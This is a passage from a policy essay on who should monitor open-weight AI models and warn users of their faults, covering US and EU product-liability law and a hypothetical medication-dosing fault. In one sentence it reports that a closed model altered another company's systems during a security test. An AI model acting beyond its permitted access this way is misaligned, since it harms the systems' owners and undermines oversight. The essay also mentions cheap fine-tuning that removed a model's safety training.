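Few other courts had accepted this kind of claim. The California judges all agreed that brand-name companies owe a duty to people who take generics, but they split four to three on whether a company keeps that duty after it sells the rights to the drug, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*. Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports that the dissent warned of "liability in perpetuity". That objection is stronger for open-weight models, because people can keep using copies long after the developer stops working on the model.

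### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products that go on the market after that date.

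The European Union now counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a product on its own.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. This exclusion would probably protect the volunteer who quantized M-8B, but it wouldn't protect the software firm, because the firm sells a product. A patient could claim against the firm for a defect that came from free software inside the letter program, so the firm has a reason to choose its model carefully.

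A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service is a harder case. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the privacy association IAPP, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. A developer that collects downloaders' contact details might lose the exclusion, depending on how it uses those details. Regulators could prevent this by confirming that collecting contact details only to send safety notices doesn't make a release commercial.

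A manufacturer can also be liable if a product becomes unsafe because it lacks a safety update, provided the manufacturer controls its updates. This rule suits the letter program well, since the firm can send updates to its hospitals, whereas M-Lab can publish new weights but can't install them.

The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. In the example of the three products built on M-30B, it could help the patient who was given penicillin, but not the lawyer's client who sublet a flat.

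### What the rulings leave open

The golf car, factory press, asbestos and drug cases don't directly address open-weight models. They don't establish whether weights given away for free are a product under US law, or how hard a developer must try to find people who use copies of the model.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a closer case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier for the chatbot app Character.AI. But the claim relied on Google's alleged role in building its models into the app. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no such role, so the ruling offers limited help to someone suing M-Lab.

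### The case for each party

The law leaves so much undecided that policymakers still have to choose who should do what. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, summarises an April 2024 workshop held by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table shows how the paper divides four of the tasks.

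| Task | Developer | Maker of a derivative | Hosting platform | Product maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give guidance to those who build on the model | Main role | Supporting role | Could help | No role listed |
| Monitor misuse and feedback | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role | Main role |
| Provide a way to report incidents | Main role | Supporting role | Main role | Main role |
| Plan for incidents and for withdrawing the model | Main role | Supporting role | Main role | No role listed |

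The developer has a main role in all four tasks because it knows how it trained the model and could help every product maker with one repair. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from the safety work it would have to do on a closed model. Meta, for example, plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although the model's closed predecessor altered another company's systems during a security test.

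This is convincing for testing before release, which a developer can do equally well for both kinds of model. It is less convincing for monitoring after release, when, as Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have little idea how people use their models. A fair duty would cover only what a developer can reach, such as public forums, reports sent to it and requests to its own hosted version. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends similar channels.

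Developers could also publish much better warnings. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the warnings were often as vague as "may generate harmful content", with no details of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. More popular models didn't have more thorough safety documentation. The researchers measured thoroughness by counting safety-related keywords, so even a card with a high count might not help a product maker.

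Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would describe the models that influenced a new model and the failures seen in testing. M-8B's card would be a good place to list the failure rate and the inputs that trigger wrong doses.

The product maker is the strongest candidate to warn users. The software firm knows which hospitals have its program, can add a filter the same day and earns money from the product. Srikumar and colleagues also find monitoring somewhat easier for product makers, who have more control over their applications. But the firm sees only its own customers' failures and may wrongly blame its own software or a careless clinician for a fault in the model. If it quietly adds a filter, its hospitals are safer, but other firms using the model still don't know about the fault.

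Hospitals and other deployers hold the records that investigators need, but the workshop's division of tasks has no column for them. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that organisations running open-weight models on their own systems may have to supply the safety controls that a closed model's provider would handle. The two companies recommend verifying where a model came from, by checking that its file has a valid digital signature from the developer, before testing its behaviour.

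That is good advice for a company with a security team. Microsoft and Nvidia also release open-weight models, so they benefit if customers do more of the work. A small clinic that buys the letter program may not know that it contains an open-weight model, and it can't check a signature if the developer never signed the file. It would be more reasonable to expect the clinic to keep the letter and its input, and to report the wrong dose to the software firm.

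Hosting platforms can reach people whom the developer can't. If a platform runs a model online, it can monitor how people use it. It can't see what people do with downloaded copies, but it could put a warning on the pages of known derivatives and email people who were logged in when they downloaded them. Srikumar and colleagues caution that platforms have more power over registered uploaders than over downloaders. They also note that reviewing every model before upload could turn a platform into a publisher. Forwarding another organisation's warning is much less work than reviewing every model, although the platform would miss derivatives whose uploaders don't name the model they're based on.

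A public body could require competing firms to send reports to one place, and would have less reason than any of them to hide a fault. Gailmard and colleagues' proposal for a central database relies on this advantage. But a public body can't notice a wrong dose until someone reports it, and it would probably need M-Lab or the software firm to help find the cause. The public body should be able to issue a warning itself if they refuse to or have gone out of business.

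### Would these duties discourage open models?

Developers might stop releasing weights if each release came with a permanent duty to monitor it. The routine work needn't be expensive. If an M-Lab employee earning $100,000 a year spent a fifth of their time reading reports and rerunning inputs, that would cost $20,000 a year in salary, compared with the earlier estimate of about $1.5 million for the computing to train M-8B. Uncertainty about lawsuits would probably deter developers more, since a single fatal overdose could lead to a claim that a small developer couldn't afford.

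A law could reduce that uncertainty by listing a few specific duties and protecting developers who fulfil them from failure-to-warn claims. For example, M-Lab might have to provide a reporting address, investigate credible reports and publish confirmed faults. It would still be liable if it hid a fault. However, some injured patients might lose a claim against M-Lab, so the software firm would need enough insurance to compensate them.

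Chae and colleagues discuss a related objection, that compulsory disclosures cost a lot and often fail to inform people. They answer that people who read model cards are usually technically skilled, unlike the readers of a nutrition label or privacy notice. That is true of most people who fine-tune models, but a doctor who uses the letter program won't read M-8B's model card, so the software firm has to explain the fault in terms the doctor can act on.

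Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that restricting access to open-weight models would push people towards informal channels and providers that regulators can't see. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is an argument against bans, whereas a duty to publish faults wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model. The argument would become relevant if developers responded to the duty by leaving the main hosting platforms, because copies would then circulate without an official page for warnings.

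Neither Chae and colleagues nor Gomes measured how many developers would stop releasing models if they had a duty to monitor and warn. A government could impose the duty on the largest developers first and check whether they release fewer models.

Volunteers are a harder case. Someone who quantizes models in their spare time can't run a reporting office. Section 5 of the Restatement applies to those "engaged in the business" of distributing components, which would probably exclude most hobbyists. But a small change can have serious effects. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for under $0.20, undermined a model's safety training.

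A volunteer could still be expected to name the parent model, describe the changes and leave the developer's warnings in place. This would take a few minutes per upload, and the platform could fill in most of it automatically.

National laws may also fail to reach foreign developers, including those behind many of the most popular models. MacCarthy argues that a government can act through the hosting platforms and cloud companies that distribute foreign models in its territory, and wants to use this power to ban dangerous models. A ban would be hard to enforce against copies already downloaded. Warnings would work better, because most people who have downloaded a model for a legitimate product want to know about its faults. A US platform could put a notice on a Qwen model's page even if Alibaba did nothing.

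The platform would need to check such notices, since a competitor could invent a fault to damage a popular model. It could require a set of inputs that reproduces the failure and give the developer a short time to respond. Product makers in the country would still have their own duties, wherever their chosen model was developed.

### One fault under four rules

Suppose M-Lab is a research institute that earns nothing from M-8B, which has had 2 million downloads. The volunteer's quantized copy has had 500,000 downloads. The software firm earns $4 million a year from the 20 hospitals that use its letter program. One hospital finds a letter with 50 mg where the notes have 5.0 mg.

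A government could assign the duty to monitor and warn in at least four ways. Under the table's assumptions, the revenue rule applies to anyone earning more than $1 million a year from M-8B, and the scale rule applies to anyone whose version has more than 100,000 downloads or users.

| Duty depends on | Who has it | Must someone warn the other 19 hospitals? | Must someone warn other product makers? |
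|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the fault | The hospital, then each party that learns of it | Yes, once the firm knows | Only once M-Lab or the volunteer knows |
| Control over the product or file | The firm for its program, M-Lab and the volunteer for their files | Yes | Yes, but M-Lab and the volunteer may never hear of the fault |
| Revenue | The firm | Yes | No |
| Scale of use | M-Lab and the volunteer | No | Yes, if they hear of the fault |

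A rule based only on knowledge rewards companies that avoid looking for faults. The Restatement partly solves this by including what a seller "reasonably should know", but M-Lab could argue that it had no way of knowing what happened in a hospital. A rule based on control assigns each correction to whoever can make it, but doesn't by itself get the hospital's report to M-Lab.

Revenue is a fair guide to who can afford the work, but not to who can warn the most people. The result also depends on which revenue counts, since Alibaba might earn nothing directly from a free model and still be far better able to investigate a fault than the software firm. Scale identifies the models worth watching, but if duties depended on it, a volunteer whose copy unexpectedly became popular would have the same duties as a large company.

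Combining several criteria would work better than relying on one. Anyone in business who learns of a likely fault would have to tell whoever supplied the model or product, and each supplier would warn the customers it can reach. Whoever controls the part that needs changing would make the correction. Those operating at a large scale would also have to look for faults, unless they are volunteers. Payments for the public database could be based on revenue.

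The main benefit would come from passing reports back to the developer. Suppose the fault causes one wrong dose in 100,000 letters, and each of the 20 hospitals produces 20,000 letters a year. The firm's program would then make about four such mistakes a year. If ten firms of the same size used M-8B, there would be about 40. Even if the firms caught and forwarded only half of them, M-Lab would receive about 20 reports a year, while each firm alone would see about two.

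M-Lab could then replay the inputs, publish the fault and ask the hosting platform to notify the volunteer and others with copies. The software firm would warn its 20 hospitals without waiting for M-Lab, because a patient could receive the wrong dose in the meantime. If M-Lab had closed, the firms would send their reports to the public database, and its operator would have to arrange the replay and issue the warning.
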